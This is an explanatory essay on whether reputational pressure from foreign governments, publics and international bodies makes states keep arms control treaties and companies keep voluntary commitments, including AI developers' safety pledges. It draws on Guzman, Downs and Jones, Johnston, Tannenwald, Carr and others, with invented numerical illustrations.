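# Reputational pressure from international opinion as a driver of compliance with arms control and voluntary commitments

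## What reputational pressure is and which commitments rely on it

Reputational pressure is the pressure on a government or company to keep its word because others will think worse of it, and perhaps treat it worse, if it does not. It matters most when there is little else to make them keep a promise. A government that has destroyed its landmines under a treaty may later find itself at war and want new ones. A company that has promised to test its AI models for dangerous abilities, which takes weeks, may learn that a rival is about to release first. Both would benefit from breaking their promise, and nobody has the power to make them keep it. Most arms agreements and nearly all AI developers' safety pledges are in roughly this position.

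An agreement without an outside enforcer has to be "self-enforcing". *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010) explains that each party to such an agreement complies as long as it gains more by continuing than by breaking it off, and that the parties punish violations themselves by cutting off future benefits. They do this through reciprocity and reputation. Reciprocity, which means answering a breach in kind, suits a trade deal or a missile limit between two rivals. It suits other commitments badly. A European government that has given up landmines will not punish a mine-layer on another continent by laying its own, and an AI developer does not punish a rival for skipping tests by skipping its own.

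Compliance therefore depends mostly on reputation, and scholars disagree about whether that is enough. Some hold that governments keep arms agreements to protect their standing. Others think that governments disregard world opinion whenever security is at stake, or that foreign criticism provokes defiance.

### Reputation, standing and world opinion

Reputation is what others expect an actor to do in future, based on what it has done. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, define it in nearly the same way and advise writers to specify what the reputation is for and who holds that view. This is useful because scholars of war often say "reputation" when they mean a reputation for resolve, or not backing down, and a government known for resolve can also be known for breaking treaties. Reputation is also different from being liked, as *Reputation as a Means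 of Deterrence and Compellence* points out. Many governments would choose a disagreeable neighbour that keeps agreements over a more likeable one that breaks them.

Standing is the esteem an actor enjoys among others, valued for itself as well as for what it brings. (Dafoe and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a position in a hierarchy of who defers to whom.) Losing a reputation for keeping agreements hurts an actor when others would have relied on its word later, but losing standing can hurt even when nobody would have. Hill (1996), in *World Opinion and the Empire of Circumstance*, gives the example of apartheid South Africa, which was shaken by its sporting isolation in the 1980s, though a cancelled rugby tour does little harm to a state's finances or military strength. Some kinds of rank, however, barely depend on conduct. A seat on the United Nations Security Council, for example,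 does not depend on the previous year's behaviour.

World opinion is the hardest of these terms to define. Shoai (2021), in *The Challenge of ‘World Opinion’*, found that journalists and politicians use it as if its meaning were obvious, while academics use it in ways that hardly overlap. One group of researchers, around Frank Rusciano, defines it as the moral judgements that governments must heed or risk isolation. This definition can't be used to test whether governments must heed those judgements, because it assumes they must. The historian Peter Stearns identifies world opinion by outrage combined with a belief in common standards for humanity, and Jaeger treats the phrase as a device that speakers use to achieve a purpose.

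The suspicion behind Jaeger's approach has some basis. Hill recalls a 1962 booklet in which Pakistan's government cited the world's press as proof that world opinion backed it against India, but 35 of the booklet's 36 citations came from Western publications.

Hill's remedy is to separate the opinion of states from the opinion of people. In the United Nations General Assembly, each government has one vote, whatever its citizens think, while polls record the views of citizens, usually country by country. So "world opinion" is best taken as shorthand for the judgements of foreign governments, foreign publics and international bodies, and the term should be dropped wherever those judgements differ.

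### Who can impose a cost

Other governments can act most directly, by refusing the next agreement, imposing sanctions, or shutting a state out of a group it wants to join. Foreign publics mostly have to work through their own governments, though they can also boycott the state's goods or avoid visiting. International bodies can investigate and condemn, and governments and publics can act on their reports.

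Only the citizens of a criticized state can vote its government out. Simmons describes a theory by Xinyuan Dai in which international pressure works mainly through these voters. International bodies with no power to punish still publish information about a government's record, and voters who want compliance use it at the next election. This requires a large number of such voters and elections that can remove the government. It also requires voters to care, which is less certain than politicians suggest. *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* notes that leaders constantly invoke the nation's reputation when selling a foreign policy, but that researchers had gathered very little direct evidence that publics care about reputation costs.

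Companies face pressure from different groups than states do. Customers can leave, employees can quit or talk to reporters, and investors can sell their shares. Regulators can turn a broken promise into a legal duty for the whole industry, a threat with no close equivalent between states, and a company may keep a pledge mainly to prevent that.

Any of these audiences may try to change an actor's conduct by shaming it, that is, by publicly criticizing it for breaking a rule or promise. Shaming backfires when it leaves the target less willing to commit, comply or disclose than before.

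### The chain that has to hold

For pressure to keep a promise alive, five things have to be true together:

1. Somebody outside sees the breach.
2. The audience judges it wrong.
3. The decision-maker expects that judgement to cost something.
4. The decision-maker cares about that cost.
5. The cost outweighs the gain from breaking the promise.

The government of Varland, an invented country, has declared that it will not sell armed drones to any state fighting a civil war. A neighbour fighting a civil war offers it $600 million for forty armed drones.

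Suppose Varland has declared that it will not sell drones to countries in civil war, but wants to sell some to a neighbour. Reputational pressure could fail to stop the sale for several reasons. Varland might ship the drones through a third country as crop-sprayers and go undetected for ten years. If photographs appear, the foreign minister might say that the neighbour is fighting bandits and that the declaration never defined "civil war", and half the audience might think the bandits deserve it. Forty governments might condemn the sale while none cancels a deal, because each would lose trade and would rather another government went first. If one does stop buying Varland's wheat, the loss falls on farmers, whose votes the defence minister deciding on the sale has never needed. The prime minister might care about the criticism and dread the next summit, but still approve the sale because the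 neighbour would otherwise fall to a faction that claims Varland's border provinces.

Each of these failures has a counterpart in the research. Being watched does seem to change behaviour. *Self-Presentation in International Law* cites an experiment in which a picture of a pair of eyes at a coffee machine made people more honest. Those people had little to hide, whereas governments, as Simmons (1998) observes in *Compliance with International Agreements*, often act in deliberately ambiguous ways and in conditions where checking is hard. Warheads in a bunker, or test results inside a company, are harder to watch than a tariff. It also helps if witnesses know about one another. Dafoe and colleagues report that a humiliation usually does much less damage when they do not.

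Judgement depends a good deal on how a commitment is worded. A precise text leaves less room for plausible denial, and a legal text may carry extra weight. In her later review, Simmons describes survey experiments by Michael Tomz in which respondents were much more likely to oppose a policy when told that it violated international law. She warns against reading too much into this, since survey answers do not translate easily into votes.

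The theory's own proponents see the expected penalty for a breach as its weakest part. Punishing a breach benefits every government but burdens the one that does it, so each may leave it to the others. Distrust may also stay limited to the issue where it arose, since a state that cheats on an arms agreement can still be a good partner in fisheries. And governments cultivate several reputations at once, so a leader may accept a worse reputation abroad in exchange for a better one at home.

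If each of the five conditions held four times out of five, independently, all five would hold together about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, since any list of necessary conditions gives a low result when multiplied this way, and these conditions tend to hold or fail together because a flagrant breach is both easy to see and easy to condemn. Still, international outrage meets only two of the five conditions, so it does little to show that the others held.

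Evidence of reputational pressure is also hard to find because decision-makers think through the likely consequences of a breach in private, before acting. Where pressure works best, there is no breach or scandal, and outsiders see only a government doing nothing. Prominent episodes of condemnation come disproportionately from cases where pressure had already failed to prevent the act.

### Signing, ratifying, complying and withdrawing

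Many treaties require a state to ratify them after signing, which means formally consenting to be bound. In most countries this requires the legislature's approval. Newspapers often report that a country has "joined" a treaty when its representative has only signed it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for treaties between states, allows signature alone to bind a state if the parties have agreed that it should.

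Before a state becomes a party to a treaty, its signature commits it to little. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes signature as expressing a willingness to continue the treaty-making process and creating a duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. That duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

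Compliance is conduct that matches the commitment, whatever the reason for it. Simmons distinguishes it from implementation, which means passing the domestic laws and regulations that are supposed to produce compliance, and from effectiveness, which means solving the problem. A badly designed agreement can have perfect compliance and no effect. For example, governments could fully comply with a ban on an obsolete weapon without protecting anyone.

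A state that lawfully withdraws from a treaty has not broken its commitment, although it may still lose standing. Many treaties contain their own exit clause. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Once it has withdrawn, the state owes nothing further under the treaty.

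Pressure can therefore succeed at one stage and fail at the next, or drive a government to withdraw from an arrangement altogether. In a case Hill mentions, the United States sidestepped the International Court of Justice's judgment against it over Nicaragua, but the Reagan administration also withdrew its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction to avoid more such judgments. The withdrawal shows that the administration was not wholly indifferent to them.

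### Compliance that would have happened anyway

A landlocked country that ratifies a ban on naval mines will comply without effort, so its compliance doesn't show whether the ban works. Hans Morgenthau, the best-known sceptic of international law in the last century, accepted that states had mostly observed it scrupulously. As Simmons recounts, he attributed this to shared interests and the balance of power.

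This difficulty applies to treaties generally, because governments choose which ones to ratify. Simmons distinguishes screening from constraint. A government that spends a year of political effort getting a treaty ratified probably meant to keep it, so the effort screens out insincere governments without changing how any government behaves. Consequences that follow a breach can constrain a government that wants to cheat by making it reconsider. Members comply in both cases, but only constraint shows that the commitment affected their behaviour. If members would have behaved the same way without the agreement, their compliance reflects a selection effect.

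Comparing members with non-members does not fully solve this problem, and it can also err in the opposite direction. If a treaty changes what everyone regards as decent conduct, governments that never ratified it may start to follow it too, and the comparison will understate the treaty's influence. The informative cases are those where a government had a strong reason to break the rule but did not, and these are rare and hard to document.

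### Three types of commitment

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law. If one party commits a material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the others gain a legal right to suspend or end the treaty, under conditions that depend on the number of parties and how the breach affects them. This remedy is useful for a treaty that limits missiles but poor for a landmine ban, because it would only permit the other parties to lay mines too.

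States also make promises outside treaty law, such as political declarations and moratoria. A moratorium is an announced halt to an activity, such as nuclear testing, that the state can call off. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or company that no court or authority enforces as such. AI developers have made many, some jointly and some through their own safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which companies began to make in 2023, are a typical example. The companies intend to keep them until regulation on the same issues takes effect, and they promise to publish reports on their own models. The text names no outside body to check those reports and sets no penalty for breaking the promises. Outside researchers assessed compliance on their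 own initiative in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored 16 companies on the eight commitments and called for public verification of future ones.

| Type of commitment | Who monitors it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty | The other parties, by their own means; an inspectorate, if the treaty has one; campaign groups | The other parties may suspend or end the treaty if the breach is material; further penalties only where the treaty or another body provides them; loss of reputation and standing |
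| Political declaration or moratorium by a state | Usually nobody by right; other governments, journalists and campaign groups as best they can | No remedy under treaty law; criticism; other states may drop their own restraint |
| Company pledge | Mostly the company itself; outside researchers and journalists, from what it publishes or employees disclose | Usually no set penalty; possible loss of customers, staff or investors; regulators may write binding rules |

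Legal scholars often argue that breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation more than breaking a political promise does. Andrew Guzman, whom Simmons quotes, calls treaties "the complete pledge of a nation's reputational capital". Simmons finds the argument reasonable, but it works only if the relevant audience thinks law creates a more serious obligation than other promises do. If it does, the commitments lower down the table have weaker reputational backing as well as weaker legal backing. Company pledges are also the easiest to break unseen, because outsiders must rely mostly on the company's own account of itself.

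## The view that governments keep arms agreements to protect their standing

### Public opinion as the enforcer

On 24 April 1908 Elihu Root, the American Secretary of State, told a meeting of lawyers in Washington why he thought states obey laws that no police force can impose on them. *Second Annual Meeting of the American Society of International Law*, a report of the meeting, credited him with special authority on the subject because he had spent a lifetime in courtrooms. Root (1908), in *La sanction du droit international*, the French printing of his address, held that public opinion, meaning the opinions of individual people inside each nation, is the best enforcer of both domestic and international law. He thought the way to strengthen international law was to build public support for it instead of building armies and navies.

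Eleven years later Lord Robert Cecil defended the Covenant of the League of Nations on the same ground. He had helped draft the Covenant, the founding treaty of the League, which the victors of the First World War set up to prevent another such war. He told the House of Commons that the League would, for the most part, not depend on force. "The great weapon we rely upon is public opinion," he said, according to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1919), and "if we are wrong about it then the whole thing is wrong".

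Under the Covenant, two governments in a dispute had to take it to an international court or to the League's Council before fighting. Six months of investigation and three months of consideration would follow, leading to publication. A government could still go to war after that, but Cecil expected that very few would, because the world would know what the quarrel was about. When critics objected that the Council could act only unanimously, he replied that an overwhelming majority would do nearly as well, since public opinion would support it.

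His main evidence was the war that had just ended. He believed Germany had lost because it had offended the conscience of mankind and had no support in the opinion of other nations. But Germany's enemies had also blockaded its ports and outnumbered its armies, so its defeat is weak evidence for the power of opinion alone.

Cecil was less confident about weapons. He expected opinion to work where one side was clearly in the wrong, but he called the limitation of armaments the most difficult problem of all. Nobody could say how to measure a country's reasonable needs or how to make sure it kept to its limit. That September, in a paper that *The League and Peace* summarized, he warned that people who relied on the Covenant's provisions to preserve peace would be living in "a fool's paradise". He put his hope in governments applying Christian principles to one another.

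Cecil assumed that governments would mind being condemned but did not explain why. Later scholars have offered two explanations. One is that a government wants others to believe its future promises, which is a concern for reputation. The other is that governments, or the people who run them, want the esteem of their peers, which is a concern for standing.

### Why a selfish government might keep its word

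The reputational explanation comes mainly from the political scientist Robert Keohane and the lawyer Andrew Guzman. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (Blandford 2011) traces it back to Keohane's 1984 argument that international cooperation depends on governments' desire to maintain their reputations as well as on retaliation. Guzman turned this into a theory of international law in *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law* (2002) and developed it in *How International Law Works* (2008).

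Guzman assumes that governments have no preference for obeying the law and no interest in the welfare of other countries. In his account, they keep promises because a government that others trust can get more in return for its next promise. Its reputation serves as collateral, which it loses if it breaks a promise.

Governments are not tempted to leave reputational punishment to others, because refusing to trust a known cheat requires no sacrifice. A government that won't sign a missile treaty with a state that broke the last one is only avoiding a bad deal.

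A short formula captures the calculation. A government complies if

p × s × V × d/(1 − d) ≥ G

Here G is what a government would gain by cheating, and p is the chance that others catch it. If they do, a share s of its partners stops cooperating. V is the yearly value to the government of cooperation with all its partners. The discount factor, d, is how much a benefit a year away is worth today, so at d = 0.9 a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.

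Suppose cheating would bring a government $10 billion, and cooperation brings it $4 billion a year. At d = 0.9, d/(1 − d) equals 9, so all future cooperation is worth $36 billion today. The government stands to lose some fraction of that, depending on p and s.

| Situation | p | s | d | Expected loss ($ billion) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach hard to see, few partners react | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 5.4 | Cheats |
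| Breach easy to see, most partners react | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 19.4 | Complies |
| Breach certain to come out, few partners react | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 10.8 | Complies, barely |
| Breach certain to come out, all partners react, short-sighted government | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 9.3 | Cheats |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much compliance depends on things other than outrage. A leader who cares little about what happens after the next election will cheat even if every partner is certain to find out and leave.

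The formula also assumes that partners never resume cooperation with a government that cheats. If they resume it after five years, the expected loss in the second row falls from $19.4 billion to about $8 billion, and the government cheats after all. Partners may well resume it, since they benefit from cooperation too.

For a government's reputation to change, its partners must also learn something from its keeping or breaking an agreement. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, imagines Iceland and Lesotho signing a treaty not to invade each other. Neither would improve its reputation by keeping the treaty, since neither wanted to invade. A breach that everybody expects is just as uninformative. If a civil war makes part of a country too dangerous for its environmental officials, other governments learn nothing about its honesty when it breaks an environmental treaty there.

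In Guzman's model, others expect a state with a good reputation to keep an agreement as long as the burden of doing so is no more than some amount X. They expect a state with a bad reputation to do so only up to a smaller amount, Y. Suppose X is 12 and Y is 6. Others learn nothing about a state's reliability when it complies at a burden of 3, because they expect either kind of state to comply, or when it cheats at a burden of 20, because they expect neither kind to comply. If the burden is between 6 and 12, a trusted state that cheats will lose trust, and a distrusted state that complies will gain some.

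In this model, the more a weapon matters to a country's survival, the more likely other governments are to expect the country to break its promise, and the less they will hold the breach against it. Reputation therefore does less to protect agreements on such weapons. The model also assumes that observers know how much a country gives up by complying. But a government that wants to rearm can exaggerate the threat it faces, and observers who half believe it will not know whether they should have expected the breach.

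Guzman himself put arms agreements among the topics that international law is "unlikely" to affect, in a passage of his 2002 article that Blandford quotes. More generally, he argues that reputation, like everything else a government considers, acts "at the margin". It may decide the matter for a government that is nearly indifferent about having a weapon, but it will not stop one that is desperate for it.

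A claim this modest is hard to refute, because a government that complies can be said to have valued its reputation more than the gain from cheating, and one that cheats to have valued it less. To test the theory, researchers need to estimate the gain before they know what the government did. The theory would be in doubt if known treaty-breakers got their next agreements on the same terms as everyone else, or if governments with many negotiations ahead of them broke their word as often as governments with few. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster thinks Guzman may overstate the role of reputation, because he does not fully explain how it could sustain much compliance.

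### Whether a broken promise adds to the alarm

Blandford thinks that Guzman was too quick to dismiss reputation as a reason to keep arms agreements. Guzman considers only the treaties a government would lose after a breach, which matter little next to a decisive weapon. But a government that breaks a security agreement also frightens its neighbours, and their response matters much more than the loss of a future treaty. They may ally against it, build more weapons of their own, or withhold informal help such as overflight rights and votes at the United Nations.

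The government in the first row of the table cheats because it expects to lose only $5.4 billion. But if its rivals would rearm after catching it, and this would cost it a further $10 billion, then a 50% chance of being caught adds $5 billion to the expected loss. The total rises to $10.4 billion, so cheating no longer pays.

Blandford acknowledges that a large new arsenal would alarm neighbours even without a treaty, but argues that breaking a treaty adds to the alarm. A treaty marks a line between acceptable and threatening conduct, so a government that crosses it shows that it will not be bound by its promises. Because all its neighbours can see the same line, they can respond together more easily. He argues, for example, that Soviet violations of wartime agreements helped to cement the Western alliance at the start of the Cold War. But the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe at the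 time, so it is unclear how the West would have responded to that army if the Soviets had kept the agreements.

An experiment can keep a military build-up the same and vary only whether it breaks a promise. In a May 2024 survey, 1,515 American adults read about a massive military build-up that either China or Japan announces in the 2030s. Some also read that the build-up departed from an earlier commitment, to peaceful development in China's case and to military restraint in Japan's. All then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

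Hearing about the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 points. The share of respondents who thought they were likely to believe China in future fell by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell by less, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the corresponding share fell by a statistically insignificant 5 points. An earlier American experiment by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro also found that a record of broken assurances made China less believable, but its respondents also read about more aggressive past behaviour. The 2024 experiment separates the two, and it supports the claim that foreign observers think less of a state for breaking its word, separately from their opinion of its weapons.

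The penalty is smaller than this suggests, however. The survey also asked whether respondents supported the change of policy, wanted to work with the government concerned, and trusted that government and its citizens. Across the two countries, only three of these eight comparisons showed a significant drop. Willingness to work with the government did not drop significantly for either country. In terms of the formula, the broken promise changed what people expected of a state but did not clearly change s, the share of partners who withdraw cooperation.

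Americans also lowered their opinion of a rival that broke a promise more than of an ally that did so. This is a problem for the theory, because a state usually has more to lose from an ally's distrust. China has little American military cooperation to lose by breaking a promise, while Japan depends on the United States for its defence, yet Japan's reputation would suffer less. The respondents were also members of the public with nothing at stake in their answers. A government deciding whether to cancel a profitable agreement might be more lenient still.

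### Praise and disapproval among diplomats

A government may also want approval for its own sake. In *Social States*, Johnston (2007) asked why states sometimes cooperate when doing so does not serve their material power. He studied Chinese diplomats in international security institutions from 1980 to 2000 and tested three ways that contact with other diplomats might have changed China's behaviour.

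The simplest of the three processes is mimicking. A delegation new to a disarmament conference copies the others because it doesn't yet know how to behave there and copying is safe. Social influence works through praise and condemnation. The delegation goes along with the group to win approval or avoid isolation, whatever it privately thinks. Persuasion changes what the delegation thinks, so it would behave the same way even if nobody were watching.

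Of social influence, persuasion and copying, only social influence is a form of reputational pressure. A government that has been persuaded will comply even if no one is watching, and one that is copying others has not yet considered how they might respond. This distinction affects how long compliance lasts, because a government that gives in to condemnation has reason to return to its old conduct once its critics lose interest or it finds more sympathetic partners.

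Johnston's landmine case concerns the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose separate protocols restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. In 1996 governments tightened its protocol on mines. The new text banned anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find, and required anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves after a set time unless soldiers laid them inside marked and guarded areas. China had long land borders and large stocks of older mines, so its army stood to lose from the new rules. China still accepted the protocol in 1998, which Johnston explains mainly by social influence. A worldwide campaign against mines was making outright refusal look bad, while no government was paying China to join or threatening to punish it for staying out.

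China's acceptance of the protocol is a good case for the theory because the usual material explanations do not apply. Still, China gave up fairly little for the approval it got. The protocol let governments postpone the detection and self-destruction rules for nine years, and China did so. It also stayed out of the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. China may have accepted the weaker agreement to resist the stronger one. That would still be a response to outside opinion, though a more calculating one than a desire for esteem.

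China's first official paper on arms control shows a similar pattern. Gill and Medeiros describe its origins in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. In August 1995 the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Asian and Pacific governments discuss security, agreed to encourage its members to publish statements of their defence policy, as several of China's neighbours already did. China published a 34-page document about three months later, and Gill and Medeiros think that concern for its image among those neighbours played an important part. But most of the document promoted China's positions, and readers could already find most of the information elsewhere.

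China was also willing to stop being transparent when it had a grievance. It had reported its arms imports and exports to a United Nations register every year since the register began, but it did not report its trade for 1997 and 1998, officially in protest at the United States for listing arms sales to Taiwan. Protesting about Taiwan mattered more to the government than whatever approval it gained by reporting.

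These are small concessions, and the theory would be stronger if it could explain larger ones. China gave up much more by signing the nuclear test ban in 1996, but Japan was withholding aid over Chinese tests at about the same time, so the motive is harder to identify. Jennifer Erickson's research on arms exports also suggests that social pressure influences governments' decisions to sign agreements more readily than it changes their arms exports.

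The social explanation makes testable predictions. If officials want esteem, they should concede more in public meetings than in closed ones, and more to countries whose respect they value than to countries they look down on. They should also respond when only embarrassment is at stake. If China had changed position only when aid or trade was at stake, or if its officials had discussed nothing else in internal papers, Johnston's account would be wrong. Such papers are hard to obtain, so much of the evidence comes from the timing of decisions and from what diplomats tell researchers afterwards.

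### Weapons that governments are ashamed to use

Some scholars think that disapproval of certain weapons has become a taboo, which most governments obey without weighing the advantages of breaking it. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald asks why the United States has not used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Fear of retaliation does not fully explain this, because the United States has since fought enemies that had no nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and the Persian Gulf. Tannenwald argues that American leaders held back partly because they, or the people whose support they needed, had come to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable.

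Some of the best evidence comes from leaders who disliked the taboo on atomic weapons. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed. Neither man seems to have had much respect for it, yet both regarded it as an obstacle. Reputational pressure should affect leaders in this way, because even a leader with no moral objection of his own has to reckon with other people's objections.

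The United States had other reasons for restraint, however. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons from 1949 and backed America's opponents in both Korea and Vietnam. American generals also had trouble finding targets in those wars that were worth a nuclear bomb.

Richard Price makes a similar argument about gas in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Artillery killed far more soldiers than gas did in the First World War, but governments came to regard only gas as uncivilized. Price therefore doubts that the cruelty of chemical weapons can explain the ban. He emphasizes the long association of poison with treachery, and an 1899 declaration in which governments renounced gas shells before any army had used them on a large scale.

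The record of gas use is mixed. Germany and Britain held large stocks of gas in the Second World War and did not use them against each other on the battlefield, but each could have retaliated. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, Japan used gas in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. The victims had little or no means of retaliating with gas, at least when the attacks began, as one would expect if fear of retaliation were the main restraint. A taboo may still explain why so many other governments with weak enemies have never used gas.

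The main challenge to the idea of a nuclear taboo came from Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria, and that the United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear weapons. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options had the same chance of success, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. A strict taboo should hold even when breaking it would be useful, but for many respondents it did not. They concluded that Americans mostly judge the use of nuclear weapons by its consequences, including the danger of setting a precedent.

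The survey results weaken the idea that the American public has a deep moral objection to nuclear use more than they weaken the claim that leaders fear a bad reputation. The respondents did not have to deal with angry allies afterward, and about half of them still chose the conventional strike when it was only half as likely to work. Tannenwald's argument also rests mainly on what officials said and did, which a survey of the public does not measure.

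Better evidence would come from records of decisions where a nuclear strike was militarily attractive and retaliation was unlikely. If officials rejected the strike because allies and neutral countries would have been appalled, they were protecting their country's standing. If they rejected it out of conscience, there was a taboo, but foreign opinion had little to do with it. If the records show that officials rejected only strikes that would not have worked, neither reputation nor a taboo is needed to explain their restraint.

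## The view that world opinion does not bind governments on security

### A world public that does not exist

In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), E. H. Carr, a former British diplomat, argued that events had refuted Cecil's faith in public opinion. Japan had seized Manchuria from China in 1931, and in February 1933 the League's Assembly condemned the seizure by 42 votes to 1, with only Japan voting against. Japan kept Manchuria and left the League.

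Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 was a better test, because British opinion was so strongly against it. More than 11 million people had just voted in the Peace Ballot, an unofficial poll that Cecil helped to run, and about ten million of them favoured economic sanctions against an aggressor. That December, newspapers revealed that the British foreign secretary had agreed to a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia, and the outcry forced him to resign. But the League's sanctions left out oil, and Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital five months later. British voters had no power over Mussolini, and the governments that could have cut off his oil chose not to.

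Carr traced Cecil's mistake to nineteenth-century liberals such as Jeremy Bentham, who trusted public opinion to keep governments honest at home. Cecil's generation assumed it would work the same way between countries. Carr doubted this because he saw power over opinion as a form of political power that goes together with military and economic power. A government with an army and a radio network can manufacture opinion as well as submit to it. He also thought appeals to the common good of mankind tended to suit the countries that were already dominant. Britain and France had large empires and wanted peace, so officials in Tokyo or Rome could easily dismiss world opinion as British and French opinion.

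Hans Morgenthau argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that modern history had not recorded a single case in which a spontaneous reaction of world public opinion deterred a government from a foreign policy. By world public opinion he meant a consensus across borders, strong enough to produce such a reaction against any government that offended it. He thought people everywhere might want freedom and security, but they meant different things by those words and judged each dispute as members of a nation. For instance, nearly everyone opposes war, but most people make an exception for a war their own country is fighting.

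Morgenthau is probably right, but he applied a very demanding standard for world opinion. A government can ignore mankind as a whole and still worry about how its most useful allies will react, and those allies may act for entirely selfish reasons. His argument therefore counts heavily against Cecil but much less against Guzman, whose theory requires only that foreign governments prefer reliable partners.

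### Why a breach in one field need not spread to others

Modern sceptics have asked how much other governments react to a broken promise. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, started from the fact that a government's reliability varies a great deal from one subject to another. United Nations officials at the time knew the United States as behind on its dues, while NATO officials knew it as a country that paid its bills. If every breach damaged a state's prospects in all its future agreements, governments would hardly ever break an agreement, and each would be about equally reliable on every subject.

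Their explanation is that the burden of keeping an agreement fluctuates. Suppose a fishing treaty is worth $2 million a year to a government and an alliance is worth $50 million, and a recession adds $5 million to the burden of keeping either one. The government will drop the treaty and keep the alliance. Its allies have no reason to worry about the breach, because they know the government values the alliance more. But if it abandoned the alliance, its fishing partners would have good reason to worry.

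When a government breaks an agreement, other governments should lower their expectations only for those of its agreements that are exposed to the same kinds of shock and that it values no more than the one it broke. After armed men in Haiti turned away American troops arriving on a United Nations mission, an American official lamented the damage to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone then called Germany to reassure it about American protection, since no German official would have thought that the United States valued the two commitments equally. NATO's members likewise fought Yugoslavia together while they were quarrelling over the banana trade.

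Sanctions seem to show that a breach in one field can lead to losses in another, but governments impose them to force a change of conduct rather than to protect themselves from a partner they distrust. The United Nations cut off Iraq's trade in 1990 because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and kept the embargo in place for years afterwards while Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors. A government acting out of distrust would cut back cooperation wherever the partner's next breach would do it the most harm. Governments that impose sanctions choose the measures that will most hurt the violator, and they also use them against states that have broken no treaty.

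This theory implies that reputation protects weak states less than powerful ones, though weak states need the protection more. A government that cheats a partner alarms only partners no stronger than the one it cheated, so it risks less by cheating a weak state. This applies to agreements such as alliances and trade deals, where a government can cheat one partner and not the rest. In an agreement whose benefits everyone shares, such as a ban on a weapon, the effect of reputation depends on how much the violator values the whole agreement.

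In the worked example above, a government stood to gain $10 billion by cheating and had an expected loss of $19.4 billion, because the breach was easy to see and most partners would react. That figure applies if a breach puts the government's cooperation on every subject at risk. If a breach endangers only a quarter of its future cooperation, the expected loss falls to about $4.9 billion, and the government cheats. It complies only if a breach endangers slightly more than half of its gains from cooperation.

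Guzman replies, according to Blandford, that a state with several reputations still has reason to protect each one. A government that expects to negotiate many arms agreements will want to be known for keeping them, whatever people think of its fisheries policy. That is true, but most governments negotiate few arms agreements in a decade, so this reputation may not matter much to them.

Blandford's own argument about alarmed neighbours is a better defence of the theory. If their rearmament would again cost the government $10 billion, a 90% chance of discovery raises the expected loss from $4.9 billion to $13.9 billion, and the government complies. But if rivals would have carried out half of that rearmament anyway in response to the new weapons, the expected loss is only $9.4 billion and the government cheats.

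Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two other legal sceptics whom Blandford discusses, add that a government may want a reputation that conflicts with keeping its word. A government that hopes to frighten its neighbours into concessions may find it useful to seem unpredictable. Blandford answers that states have more often joined forces against a threatening power than given in to it, which would mean that the strategy usually fails, though a government can still try it.

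Downs and Jones are less dismissive of reputation than many people who cite them. "Reputation matters, just not so much as some might like," they write. They expect it to help most in trade and security, because shocks in those fields affect many other agreements. They leave a state's standing out of their theory, but allow that a breach may damage standing at least as much as it damages reputation. Their objection therefore still counts against the idea that one broken promise endangers all the others, but it does not apply to diplomats who simply dislike being isolated.

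### Leaders who will be gone before the costs arrive

States make treaties, but particular governments decide whether to keep them. Rachel Brewster argued in *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009) that this weakens the reputational theory. If a bad reputation belongs to a government, the next government can start afresh. If it belongs to the state, it lasts longer, but the leader who broke the promise suffers only part of the damage and leaves the rest to successors. She drew on Michael Tomz's study of government debt, which found that a single government can often change how lenders see a country.

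Suppose that in the worked example all the government's future cooperation is again at stake, but its leader has a one-in-five chance of losing office each year and does not care what happens afterwards. The expected loss to the leader falls from $19.4 billion to about $5.6 billion. The threat would deter only a leader whose expected time in office was more than eleven years.

Guzman argued in a 2002 article that whether a new government escapes its predecessor's reputation depends on the circumstances. Some leaders also expect to stay in power long enough to suffer the damage to their reputations themselves. Blandford pointed out in 2011 that the same people had long made the decisions in several of the states that most worried the West, including Iran and North Korea. By Brewster's logic, such rulers should take more care of their reputations than democratic leaders do. North Korea's departure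 from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 suggests that expecting a long rule is not enough to secure compliance when the ruler thinks a weapon will keep him in power.

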